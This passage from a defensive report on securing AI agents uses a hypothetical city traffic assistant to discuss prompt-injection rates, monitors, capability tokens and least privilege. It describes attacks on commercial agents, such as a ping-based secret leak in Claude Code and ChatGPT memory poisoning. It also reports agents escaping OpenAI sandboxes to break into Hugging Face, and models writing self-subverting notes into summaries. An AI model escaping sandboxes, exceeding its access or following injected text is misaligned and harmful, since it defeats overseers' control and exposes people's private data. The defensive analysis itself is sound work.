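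| | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. MetaSecAlign's rate was 2% on a fixed set of attacks, and the Data Sentinel paper had reported that its detector missed almost nothing. Nasr and colleagues also found low rates for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching when they used old attacks, which succeeded as little as 1% of the time. The defences had been trained or designed around attacks that were already known.

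On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the crowd of human attackers succeeded in all of them. The crowd's result pools attempts by hundreds of people, so it doesn't show what a single attacker could do in an afternoon.

The study has limits that matter to a designer. The researchers allowed themselves a great deal of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much computing power that would take. They also chose the attack they expected to work best against each defence, and tested different defences on different tasks, so readers can't use the table to rank them. Nasr and colleagues still consider the screening models useful against careless or opportunistic attackers, although combining several of them did not keep the adaptive attacks out. A city that bought one could expect fewer successful attacks from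 pranksters, but little protection from a determined stalker with technical help.

### What the rates for newer models mean

AI companies now publish prompt-injection rates for their own models, and these have fallen quickly. The table gives some results from 2026.

| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen, one attempt | 17.8% |
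| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, by the 200th attempt | 78.6%, or 57.1% with added safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browsing the web, per attempt | 31.5%, or 0.5% with added safeguards |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browsing the web, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | General test by the security firm Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Instructions hidden in material the agent reads | 3.77% |

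The figures for Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat and those for Opus 5 from The Decoder, which also gives a figure of 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8 on the Gray Swan test. The last row comes from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, which adds that direct attacks, in which the user is the attacker, succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol only about 0.05% of the time. The trend has continued. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October, is also a clear improvement.

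A city can't infer its own risk from such a table, because the same model can perform very differently in different settings. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted programming environment, but more than one in six first attempts succeeded when it worked through a screen. The zero for Opus 5 is impressive but rests on 129 scenarios. Even if those were a random sample of real attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. A stalker can also make more attempts than the fixed number in the tests.

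Repeated attempts change the picture a great deal. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 1% and *n* at 100, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, so an attacker who files a hundred reports with the city will probably get at least one through. At 3.77% the chance over a hundred attempts is about 98%, and at 0.05% it is about 5%. Cutting the rate for a single attempt is therefore well worth doing, but a rate that looks negligible for one report may still be unacceptable for a public form that anyone can use repeatedly.

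Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate an attacker's chance of success. Under the formula, an attacker with a 17.8% chance per attempt would have an 86% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and would be almost certain to succeed long before the 200th. Against Opus 4.6, the measured figure at the 200th attempt was 78.6%, probably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. In an extreme case, a 1% success rate could mean that attacks always work on one task in a hundred and never work on the other ninety-nine. A hundred attempts on a randomly chosen task would then have a 1% chance of at least one success, compared with 63% under the formula.

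The formula also assumes that the attacker learns nothing from failure. A real attacker can read the city's reply, see what the assistant did with the hidden text and write a better version. The adaptive attacks raised success rates from 1 or 2% to above 95% in this way. Wording that works once can work again, perhaps against every other city that uses the same model. But a run of failed attempts may alert the city, which is why David C recommends logging failed requests to tools. The 63% is best taken as a warning about how small rates add up, not as a forecast for any particular system.

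### Putting the model outside the trusted base

The trusted computing base consists of the parts that must work correctly for the whole system to be secure. If only the model's refusal stops a stranger from searching the city's cameras, the model is part of that base. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that this would look odd elsewhere in computing. Processors have a feature that stops them from running data as if it were a program, and nobody would want a version that worked only most of the time. If a model correctly refuses 99% of forbidden requests, an attacker can still look for the other 1%.

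*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia, three American universities and two other organisations, argues that designers should treat the model as an operating system treats an ordinary program, which may ask for anything but gets only what the rules allow. An authorised user, an administrator or the developer sets the rules, and nothing the agent reads can loosen them. A reference monitor, the checking mechanism that James Anderson's panel described in 1972, checks every action the agent requests against the rules before it happens.

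Suppose the $50 report arrives, apparently about a blocked lane on Mill Road, and the model follows the text hidden in it and requests a citywide search for the woman in the attached photograph. The request goes to the monitor, a small conventional program between the assistant and the search program. Under the monitor's rules, a task that began with a public report may search only by place and time, and only near the place reported, so the monitor refuses the request and no footage is released. It doesn't need to find the hidden text or recognise an attack to do this, and it would also refuse if the model had made a mistake or were pursuing some aim of its own.

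For this to work, the monitor needs a way to determine that the task began with a public report without relying on the model. The program that hands the report to the model must therefore record where the task came from, in a place the model can't write to. The model might also attack the monitor, so the monitor must safely handle malformed or hostile requests.

The monitor helps only if nothing can bypass it. For an agent, Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation covers reading files, running commands, using the network and saving lasting data. Four of the ten flows in the city's diagram leave the assistant: queries to the search program, new signal timings, answers to operators and replies to residents. A team would probably remember to check the first two, but the replies are easy to overlook because they look like conversation. Yet an email to a stranger is the simplest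 way for footage records to leave the city's systems.

The check also has to happen at a point where the effect of a request is clear. Some agents work a web browser by moving the pointer and pressing keys, and the position of a click on the screen doesn't show a monitor whether it will delete a message or open it. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, which instead checks the requests the browser sends to the website, because these specify what the agent is about to do. The city's task is easier because a request to search the Mill Road cameras between eight and nine already specifies the cameras and times, which a rule can check.

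Attackers can mislead a second language model acting as the monitor, just as they can mislead the first. Such a monitor could understand requests that no simple rule covers, but the system would again depend on a part that works only most of the time.

### Eleven attacks and the principles they broke

To support their position, the researchers identified which security principles were violated in each of eleven attacks demonstrated on commercial agents. Many attacks violated more than one.

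| Principle | Attacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow: secrets must not reach places with no right to them | 11 | Microsoft 365 Copilot hid a user's private data in a harmless-looking link |
| Least privilege | 6 | The coding agent Devin could use a testing tool to put its whole file system on the internet |
| Complete mediation | 3 | Encoded text in an uploaded file got past DeepSeek's checks and ran as a program in the victim's browser |
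| Tamper resistance: nobody can alter the trusted parts | 2 | The coding agent Amp could edit the settings file that listed which commands it might run |
| Allowance for human error | 2 | A web page got an agent to paste a harmful command into a terminal, an old trick for use on people |

The count for information flow is the most striking, but it partly reflects how the researchers chose their cases. Ten of the eleven attacks come from one security researcher, Johann Rehberger, who looks for ways to get agents to leak data or run an outsider's commands. The researchers also sorted the attacks loosely. Their description of an attack on the code editor Cursor mentions four principles, but their table marks only two. The counts therefore can't show how often each kind of failure occurs in the world, but they do show that conventional security principles, most of them decades old, apply to all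 eleven attacks.

An attack on Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, shows how a check can take place and still fail. The agent asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown addresses, but its rules exempted ping, a common command for testing whether another computer responds. Ping first looks up the other computer's name, which sends that name over the network, and an instruction hidden in a code file got the agent to put secret keys into the name. The rules allowed the command because somebody had treated ping as harmless without considering everything it does.

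### Memory, tools, packages and other agents

If designers distrust the model because strangers' text can steer it, they also have to distrust everything else that supplies it with text or acts on its requests.

Memory can make the effects of a single successful injection last. Rehberger showed that a malicious web page or document could plant instructions in the memory where ChatGPT's Mac application stored its user's preferences. From then on, the application sent all the user's conversations to the attacker's server, even if the user never visited the malicious page again.

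An agent may also corrupt its own memory without outside influence. When a long task fills the space a model has for text, the agent system has the model summarise the work so far and continues from the summary. Willison describes a report in which OpenAI found that some of its models, during training, wrote instructions into these summaries that subverted their own later behaviour. Checking whether outside text ever reached the memory is therefore not enough. In the city, a note the assistant wrote last week should carry no more authority than the report that prompted it, and no note should be able to authorise a search.

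A tool's description is a harder case, because the model has to follow it to use the tool. The same is true of "skills" and add-ons, which are sets of instructions that users download to teach an agent new tasks. Web browsers face a similar problem when a page loads other people's programs, so they track the address each program came from and limit what it can access. Christodorescu and colleagues note that agents generally lack both protections. In the city, a monitor that allows queries to only one address would keep a false tool description from making the agent send out a copy of every search.

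A service that delivers software packages to a sandboxed agent can also give the agent a way out. In 2026 OpenAI was training and testing agents, with some of the models' own safeguards turned off, in sandboxes meant to isolate them from each other and from the internet. The agents could fetch software from a shared package service, and according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, they used it to pass messages between sandboxes and make internet requests that the network rules should have prevented. They went on to break into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. No outside attacker was directing them. OpenAI had restricted the agents' direct connections, but the package service would make connections on their behalf, which made it an ordinary confused deputy, of a kind that can be fixed.

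An AI system should treat messages from other agents like messages from strangers, even if the other agent belongs to a respectable organisation. Suppose the city connects its assistant to the bus company's agent, and that agent writes that an operator has approved a citywide search. The bus company's agent may have read a malicious message and passed on the contents in its own words. The monitor should look for the approval in the city's records, where an operator would have entered it.

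### Whether better models would be enough

People who prefer to improve the model have good evidence for their view. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's browser tests without added safeguards, hijacking attempts succeeded 50.7% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.6, 31.5% against Opus 4.8 and 5.9% against Mythos Preview. With safeguards on, one attempt in two hundred succeeded against Opus 4.8. Few attackers will bother with a target that resists so well if there are easier ones. Such gains also reach every customer without anyone having to redesign a system.

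Outside controls take more effort and can make the agent less useful. The rule that confines a report to nearby cameras would also stop the assistant from following a hit-and-run driver across the city, and a resident with a good reason for asking would have to wait for an operator. The problem is harder for coding agents, because their users give them a new kind of task every hour. Christodorescu and colleagues imagine a developer who tells an agent to comment on a bug report that the work is done. The agent needs permission only to open that report and comment on it. The developer then asks for a summary of the report, which requires different permissions, but the agent has already read text from strangers that could influence any new rules it helps write.

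The hardest problem with rules is getting them to match what people want. A colleague would understand "Do not share sensitive data", but a monitor needs a rule that specifies which data, and that depends on who is asking and why. Researchers have built systems that use a language model to translate such instructions into formal rules, generally with no guarantee that the translation is right. If the resulting rules wrongly allow an attack, the monitor will let it through even when it enforces them perfectly.

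*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts most of this. It agrees that better models substantially reduce successful attacks, and it supports combining the two approaches, as Claude Code now does by adding permission rules and an optional sandbox to a model's assessment of each action. But it rejects relying on the model alone, because the model's reading of an ambiguous request would then decide what the user had authorised, with nothing fixed to check it against. A model's behaviour can also vary from one run to the next, and even a model that always gives the same answer to the same text may give a different one when an attacker changes a few words. Using a second model to guard the first helps, but attackers have found ways to get past both together.

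Written rules have some advantages over training. An engineer can explain why the monitor refused a request, and can check the rules against a specification without imagining every attack. Tightening the rules also never permits an action they already blocked, as long as the monitor works and stays the same. Training gives no such assurance. Alongside its good results for Opus 5.5, Anthropic reports that the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions. Rules can still fail to match what people want, and the researchers admit that this problem is unsolved. But a bad rule fails the same way each time, so someone can find and correct it, as with the exception for ping.

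Another objection is that no outside control will hold a sufficiently capable model, and the Hugging Face incident seems to support this. The researchers reply that the sandboxes failed for familiar reasons: the package service gave the agents an unchecked route to the internet, more network access than they needed and a way to communicate. This is true, but it only partly answers the objection, because almost any break-in can be described afterwards as a failure to apply some principle, and the engineers at OpenAI presumably knew the principles. The researchers also concede that containment is difficult when it depends on large, general-purpose services.

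The strength of the objection depends on what the agent is for. The city's assistant has two tools that act on the world and sends messages to two groups of people, so its monitor could be a few pages of rules that a careful team can check by hand. An agent that writes and runs its own programs can attempt almost anything a computer can do, so whoever builds its monitor has to anticipate what all those programs might reach.

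## Giving each part only the authority its task needs

A monitor can refuse a citywide search only if somebody has decided how much of the city an agent may search in response to a resident's report. The usual guide is least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder stated for programs whose needs a designer could work out in advance. An agent's needs can change during a task, so it may need access to three cameras at nine o'clock and a signal controller at ten. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore defines least privilege for agents as a scope of access that changes with the task, with explicit authorisation for anything extra.

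### The confused deputy

In the late 1970s Tymshare, which rented out time on shared computers, lost its billing records because of a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run. The compiler was working as its programmers intended. Norm Hardy tells the story, with inessential details changed, in his 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*.

The compiler kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare gave it the right to write to any file there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. The billing file was in the same directory, and one user named it as the output file. That user had no right to change the billing file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the company's bills with debugging output.

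Hardy traces the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority, the user who ran it and its own licence. The compiler had no way to indicate which authority it was using when it tried to open a file. A list of forbidden file names would have needed a new entry for every new sensitive file. Tymshare added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. The full rule for opening a file eventually contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

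His remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user who had no capability for the billing file could not have passed one on. The city can similarly attach a token to each report, listing the cameras the assistant may search for that report. The assistant then has no operator's authority to use by mistake while it handles a resident's report.

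A confused deputy can do far more damage when it is an agent with broad access. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published in May 2026 with agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, describes an imaginary organisation that lets an agent approve purchases and write to suppliers. To avoid delays, the organisation gives the agent wide access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at the start. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. No alert goes off, and the logs look normal because every action appears under the trusted agent's name.

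### Five places to cut an agent's authority

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) lists five levels at which a designer can apply least privilege. The table applies them to a report of a blocked lane on Mill Road.

| Level | Question | In the city |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Which tools can the agent see? | Search by place and time, but not by face or number plate |
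| Calls | Does this step need this tool? | The assistant may search footage, but a blocked lane gives it no reason to change the signals |
| Arguments | On what, and how much? | Three cameras near Mill Road, from 7.30 to 9.30 |
| Data returned | How much comes back? | Video with faces and number plates blurred |
| Delegation | What may the agent pass on? | The bus company's agent may learn that the lane is blocked, but gets no access to footage |

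The simplest way to reduce an agent's authority is to remove a tool, since hidden text can't make an agent use a tool it doesn't have. But the remaining tools are still as powerful as before. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, give the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub, where developers keep code in projects called repositories. One common kind of access token lets the assistant use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its user can reach. To summarise the open issues in a single repository, the assistant needs just two read-only tools.

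The middle levels require knowledge of the task. *SkillScope* (2026), a study of add-on skills for agents, points out that the same action by the same skill can be legitimate for one task and excessive for another. Many agent systems can't make that distinction. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes their privilege management as limited and cites IronClaw, which governs its sandboxed tools with just four permissions.

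### What a credential can reach

In the city, limiting the arguments makes the biggest difference. One camera-day is a day of footage from one camera.

Standing credential: 4,000 cameras × 30 days = 120,000 camera-days

Token for one report: 3 cameras × 2 hours = 6 camera-hours = 0.25 camera-days

An attacker who hijacks the assistant through the Mill Road report gets at most six hours of video from one neighbourhood, whereas the standing credential gives access to 480,000 times as much footage.

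The difference grows with time, because a standing credential also covers whatever the cameras record next. Someone who stole it and went unnoticed for a year could see the 30 days already stored and 365 new ones, a total of 1.58 million camera-days. The token needs its own expiry time, perhaps ten minutes, as well as the two-hour limit on the footage. Otherwise, a thief could use the token for as long as the city kept the recording.

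Small tokens add up, so an attacker who files 400 reports could collect 100 camera-days of footage from places they choose. Wei and Xiong point out that if each task has a limit of *B*, a person who splits a goal into *n* tasks can get *nB*. The city should therefore also limit how much footage all public reports together can search in a day. A prankster could use up that allowance and block real reports, but this is less harmful than letting a stalker assemble a week of someone's movements.

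Camera-days measure how much footage is accessible, but the harm depends on what the footage shows. Six hours of footage from one camera outside a clinic may reveal more than a month of footage from one on an empty ring road. The city might exclude some cameras from public reports.

### Separate identities and short-lived credentials

The city's assistant still uses one account for every search. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise giving each agent its own identity and cryptographic keys, keeping a register of approved agents, and refusing any agent or key that isn't on it. The city could run two copies of the assistant, one for reports and one for operators, each with its own identity.

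Even a correct identity shouldn't be enough to open anything. In the scheme that OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes, each task gets a token that records who started it and for what purpose, and the agent exchanges this for a short-lived credential for a particular resource and action. For Mill Road, the exchange would go like this:

1. The program behind the public form records that a resident has reported a blocked lane on Mill Road at about 8.30.
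2. The assistant proves its identity to a credential service.
3. The service looks up what a blocked-lane report allows and issues a token for three cameras, two hours of footage and ten minutes of use.
4. The search program checks the token at every query.
5. After ten minutes the token stops working, whether or not the assistant has finished.

The second step solves what Surapani and colleagues call the bootstrap paradox, in which an agent seems to need a credential to request one. The agent starts with an identity that only lets it make the request. OpenAI also recommends keeping credentials out of the text the model reads. A conventional program can attach the token to the query instead, so an attacker who gets the model to repeat everything it has read won't obtain the token.

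Checking permissions at every query matters because what an agent should be allowed to do can change during a task. In another of the agencies' imaginary cases, a customer-support agent gets its permissions at start-up and keeps relying on those stored decisions. An attacker who takes over its scheduling component can then use sensitive account functions without the new check that each use should have required. The permissions of the person making the request also matter. The agencies imagine an agent that installs software updates and can write to any file. An insider who doesn't work in IT tells it to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it, and nobody has checked whether the insider's do.

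A limit can also get lost between the policy and the check. Wei and Xiong describe a policy that permits sending one summary to Alice. The organisation turns it into a credential to send mail, and the mail service checks only that the credential is valid, so nothing stops the agent from writing to Bob. The city would make the same mistake if its token contained only the permission "may search footage". The token has to include the camera numbers and times, and the search program has to check them.

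### Why an agent's needs are hard to predict

A designer can list what a conventional program needs by reading its code, but an agent plans after it receives the task and may change the plan halfway through. Wei and Xiong compare two plans for writing a report from confidential records, one that does the work locally and one that sends the records to an outside analysis service. The second plan needs permission to send the records, even though the task doesn't require anyone outside to see them. They conclude that applying least privilege should mean first comparing the possible plans, then granting only the permissions the best one needs.

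Permissions that look harmless individually can also cause problems together. An assistant that can read a person's calendar, location, email and contacts may work out a relationship that none of the four would reveal alone. OpenAI's guide describes an invoice agent that notices the company's document-signing subscription is about to lapse. The agent is allowed to pay that supplier, and the amount is within its limit, so it tries to renew. It has permission for each step, but the company asked it to process invoices and has not decided to sign a new contract.

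Permissions are also hard to derive from ordinary language. The instruction "Triage these tickets" doesn't specify which records the agent may open or how long it may keep access. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites a study in which leading models omitted permissions a task needed and granted unused or sensitive ones. Making such a model stricter or more lenient would reduce one kind of error and probably increase the other.

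### Narrowing permissions for each task

In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) measured both kinds of error using 600 invented work requests at an imaginary company with six departments. Each request was labeled with the permissions it needed, out of a possible fifteen. A fixed rule first limited the agent to permissions its department might ever use. A small language model, trained on 500 of the requests, then predicted which permissions each task needed.

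Noyan weighted each permission by risk and measured how much exposure was removed compared with granting all fifteen. The department limits removed 27.9% of the weighted exposure, and adding the model's predictions raised this to 84.4%. That is a large gain for a model small enough to run on a company's own machine. But the measure counts every permission removed, including those the task needed, so a system that granted no permissions would score 100%.

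The model denied at least one necessary permission in 21% of the test tasks. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should do this in fewer than 10%. At a standard setting, the model also granted an unnecessary permission in 23% of tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5, given six examples, denied too much in only 11% of tasks but granted too much in 42%. Adjusting the thresholds did not bring either model up to Noyan's standard. The percentages are rough because there were only 100 test tasks, but the small model missed the target by a wide margin.

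The predictions also depend on a task description that an attacker may be able to influence, and Noyan acknowledges that a poisoned description will lead the model to grant too much authority. This rules out the method for the city's public form, where an attacker's report would be the task description. Since the city has only a few kinds of report, it can instead use a fixed table, with one row for blocked lanes and another for broken lights.

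Some systems keep narrowing an agent's authority as it works. Surapani and colleagues describe AgenTRIM, which filters the agent's tools at each step, and PAuth, which derives limits from parts of the written task. They warn that a manipulated request to PAuth could cover a broader part of the task than the user intended.

### Making authority expensive to hold

Elastic least privilege, proposed by Parkinson and colleagues, lets an agent temporarily exceed a small baseline of authority. Each extra permission lasts for a limited time and draws on a budget that refills slowly. A separate program issues the permissions and tracks the budget, so the limits hold whatever the model does.

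The price depends on how much power the agent holds and how close it is to a forbidden combination. In the proposal's example, an agent may never combine reading untrusted text, holding sensitive data, and being able to change or send things outside. If *φ* is the share of that combination already present, the price per minute is

total weight of the extra permissions × 1 / (1 − *φ*)

Reading has a weight of 1 and writing a weight of 3. An agent that has read public comments already has one of the three properties, so *φ* is 1/3 and the multiplier is 1.5. Reading a public repository's code then costs 1.5 units a minute. Permission to write there adds a second property and raises the multiplier to 3, so holding both permissions costs (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute. Repeated requests also raise the cost. The issuing program never grants a permission that would give the agent the third property.

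The proposal illustrates this with a simulation. An agent repairing a program reads the code first, then borrows write access for six minutes, which uses 93 units of its budget. Borrowing both read and write access for 20 minutes from the start would have used 240. In a simulated attack, a hidden instruction makes an agent request one private repository after another. It gets eight before its remaining budget is too small for a ninth, and the ban on combining access to private repositories with permission to publish stops it from publishing any of them. The numbers are illustrative, and the budget limits only how much access an agent holds and for how long, while a disclosure can take seconds.

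The proposal also assumes that agents will choose cheaper tools when they see these prices. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, tested part of this assumption on eight models and 544 tasks. For each task, the model could choose from three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, any of which would do the job. To change an employee's manager, for instance, it could use the normal personnel system or write directly to the database. The first call to each ordinary tool failed with a temporary error. A second call would have worked, but the model was also free to use the powerful tools.

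The table gives the results for Qwen3.5-397B, the model that improved most on the second measure.

| Added to the model's instructions or tools | Used a powerful tool before trying every ordinary one | Finished without a powerful tool |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 38.4% | 18.8% |
| A label showing each tool's privilege | 19.1% | 21.5% |
| An instruction to prefer least privilege | 9.9% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 51.1% |

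The labels halved the rate of early escalation but hardly changed how many tasks the model finished safely. It usually tried each of the three ordinary tools once and then used a powerful one. The instruction helped more, probably because it included advice to retry. Labels showing response times instead of privilege did not reduce early escalation in any of the eight models, so the content of the labels mattered.

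Without any help, Claude Sonnet 4.6 escalated early in only 1.5% of tasks, but it completed only 19.9%. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the fault. The test counts this as a failure to complete, although many employers would be happy with it. Stronger models have since appeared and may behave differently. Even in the best result in the table, almost half the tasks did not finish safely, so labels can't replace enforcement. The test also had no budget that an agent could exhaust, so it did not test the central mechanism of elastic privilege.

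### Counting what other agents can do

Limits on individual agents can fail to restrict what several agents can do together. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes counting an agent's influence over other agents as part of its authority. Suppose the city's parking department runs an agent that issues fines and reads the traffic assistant's notes. The assistant has no permission to fine anyone, but a false note from it could lead to a fine.

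The method draws each agent as a point and adds an arrow where one agent can influence another, either by writing something the other reads or by exchanging messages with it. To leave out trivial links, it measures how far apart the two agents' permitted actions lie in the organisation. If the smallest unit containing both resources is *D* levels below the top, the distance is 2^−(2*D* + 1), multiplied by a factor between 1 and 2 for sensitivity. Before that factor is applied, two resources with only the whole city in common (*D* = 0) are 1/2 apart, and two inside the traffic office, one level down, are 1/8 apart. The security team chooses the distance at which a link gets an arrow, then follows the arrows to see what each agent could cause.

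Parisel offers a theory with an illustrative example, so the method's practical value is still unknown. An arrow shows that one agent could influence another, but a message might still fail to change the other agent's behaviour. In a large company the method might produce more warnings than anyone could check. The city could sensibly use it once, before connecting the assistant to the bus company's agent. Task-based narrowing and elastic privilege would still have to control what each agent does while it runs.

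### How permissions grow back

Permissions tend to accumulate because people complain when a missing one stops their work, while an unnecessary one causes no trouble until somebody misuses it. Parkinson and colleagues cite one security vendor's finding that accounts in the cloud systems it analysed used only 1% of their permissions, and a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more permissions than they needed. These figures cover accounts and workflows in general, but agents often inherit the same credentials. Regular reviews can remove unused permissions, although someone has to keep the rare ones that matter in an emergency.

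A supplier's update can also widen an agent's authority, for instance by adding face search to the footage program. Surapani and colleagues recommend a new approval whenever an agent gains a tool or a tool's description changes.

Shared credentials are another common failure. If five agents use one key, a thief who steals it from the least secure one gets the access of all five, and the log can't show which agent acted. Cancelling the key stops all five, so staff may hesitate to do it. Some agents don't appear in any register because an employee set them up with a personal key. Surapani and colleagues warn that burdensome approval procedures encourage this, and advise making the official route easier than the unofficial one.

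Controls that are too strict can lead people to grant more access than loose ones would. An operator whose task fails three times in a morning may approve the next request without reading it, or ask the administrator for full access. One vendor reported that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests may have been reasonable, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness, but a harmful request would reach users who were used to approving nearly all of them.

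### What to measure

A count of blocked attacks doesn't show whether people can still do their work. Surapani and colleagues want designers to report false denials, user burden and delay as well. Wei and Xiong define six measures of authority but have not yet validated them at scale. The city could combine the two sets of measures.

| Measure | In the city | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Authority used | Share of the permitted footage that the assistant searched | Tokens are too broad |
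| False denials | Legitimate reports that failed for lack of a permission | Tokens are too narrow |
| User burden | Approvals an operator gives per completed task | Operators have stopped reading requests |
| Violations | Footage released outside a token's limits | Something bypasses the check |
| Revocation delay | Time from cancelling a token to the last search it allowed | A program relies on old decisions |
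| Duplicate actions | Signal changes that happened twice after a retry | Repeated requests evade a limit |
| Added delay | Seconds that the checks add to each search | Staff will want to turn them off |

The city has to read these figures together, because it can improve almost any one of them by making another worse. If it received 200 reports a day and wrongly refused 21% of them, as in Noyan's test, operators would have 42 extra cases a day. Giving the tokens broader permissions would reduce that number, but tasks would then use a smaller share of the authority they were granted. To check whether operators read what they approve, the city could occasionally send them a harmful test request and count how often they approve it.

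### Whether agents should do only low-risk work

The May 2026 guidance says these controls aren't mature enough to rely on. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. It also suggests considering whether a repetitive process needs an agent, since an organisation might be able to simplify or drop the process instead. Taken literally, the advice rules out most of what the city's assistant does.

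The case against such a strict rule is that many of the most useful tasks involve money, health records or other sensitive material. OpenAI recommends starting with a narrow purpose and widening an agent's access as evidence grows that the limits work. It warns that controls which get in the way of legitimate work can push staff towards tools with less oversight. OpenAI sells agents, so it benefits from their wider use, and its guide relies on examples rather than measurements. The warning is still plausible, because people often set up tools without asking.

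When an AI assistant is kept away from sensitive work, someone else has to do it. If the assistant may not see any footage, an operator has to check every blocked lane. An operator with a standing login can reach 120,000 camera-days of footage and might accept a $5,000 bribe, so an assistant with a token for only a quarter of a camera-day could be safer. However, a hidden instruction that works on one assistant may work on every copy of it, whereas a bribe buys only one operator.

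The two positions are closer than they seem. The agencies attribute their caution to immature practices and standards, and the same guidance explains how to handle high-impact actions with short-lived credentials and human approval. Noyan's results support caution where a model has to work out the permissions for each new task. They are less relevant to an agent with a few fixed kinds of task, for which people can write the limits in advance. The city could begin with broken lights, which the assistant can check against the signal controller's fault records without any footage. If that goes well, the city could add the three-camera token for blocked lanes and leave face searches to the operators.

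## Keeping untrusted content away from secrets and actions

The token for the Mill Road report limits an attacker to six hours of video from three cameras. That may be enough for a stalker to find out who visited one house, if the assistant describes the video in its reply. The attack works because the same assistant reads a stranger's text, sees private footage and can write back to the stranger. A designer can remove one of these abilities, or keep all three and control how information moves between them.

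### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", warns against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Researchers had already used this combination to steal data from more than a dozen products, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Copilot. The companies usually responded by blocking the route by which the data left. People who connect their own tools to an agent have nobody to do this for them, and a single tool may combine all three. For example, a connection to GitHub let an agent read bug reports that anyone could file, open private code, and publish changes where the attacker could see them.

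It is easy to overlook some of the ways data can leave a system. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains that in the attack on the memory of ChatGPT's Mac application, the application loaded an invisible image from the attacker's server. The image's web address contained the user's data, so requesting the image sent that data to the attacker.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the warning into a design rule. Within one session, an agent may have at most two of these properties:

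- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input;
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- **C:** it can change things or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three should not work without supervision, which usually means a person approves its actions. The city's assistant has all three when it handles a resident's report, so the city has to either remove one of them or have the assistant supervised.

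| Property removed | Change to the assistant | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | Residents pick the street, time and problem from menus, and the assistant never sees their words or photographs | Staff handle unusual reports |
| B | The assistant reads and answers a report without access to footage | An operator checks the cameras |
| C | The assistant reads the report and the footage, and drafts a reply for an operator to send | Residents wait longer |

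The first option is weaker than it looks because anyone can hold a written sign up to a camera. The footage is therefore untrusted input as well as private data, so an assistant allowed to view it has both A and B from the start.

Willison's trifecta covers only data theft. In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), he welcomes Meta's rule because it also covers changes, such as a false flood report that alters the traffic signals. But he soon objected that Meta's diagram marked the pair A and C as "safe", although an agent with no private data can still do harm. If the city let an agent read reports and post notices on a public traffic page, a prankster could get it to announce a false road closure and send thousands of drivers the wrong way. Meta calls the rule a supplement to least privilege and warns that it does not prevent mistakes or less serious results of prompt injection.

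The rule applies to a session, which starts with the model's context empty. An agent can change which of the properties it has during a session, as long as no attack can get from A through B to C. Meta's example is an agent that browses the internet, then loses its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. A fresh session helps only if the agent brings no notes into it from an earlier one.

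### Sandboxes and shared services

A sandbox limits which files, programs and network addresses a piece of software can reach. The software that connects a model to its tools does not necessarily provide one, as OpenAI points out, so the city has to set one up separately. The city could give each report its own sandbox, with temporary storage that it deletes after sending the reply. If all reports shared one folder, a file planted through one report could influence how the assistant handled the next, and one resident's address could appear in the reply to another.

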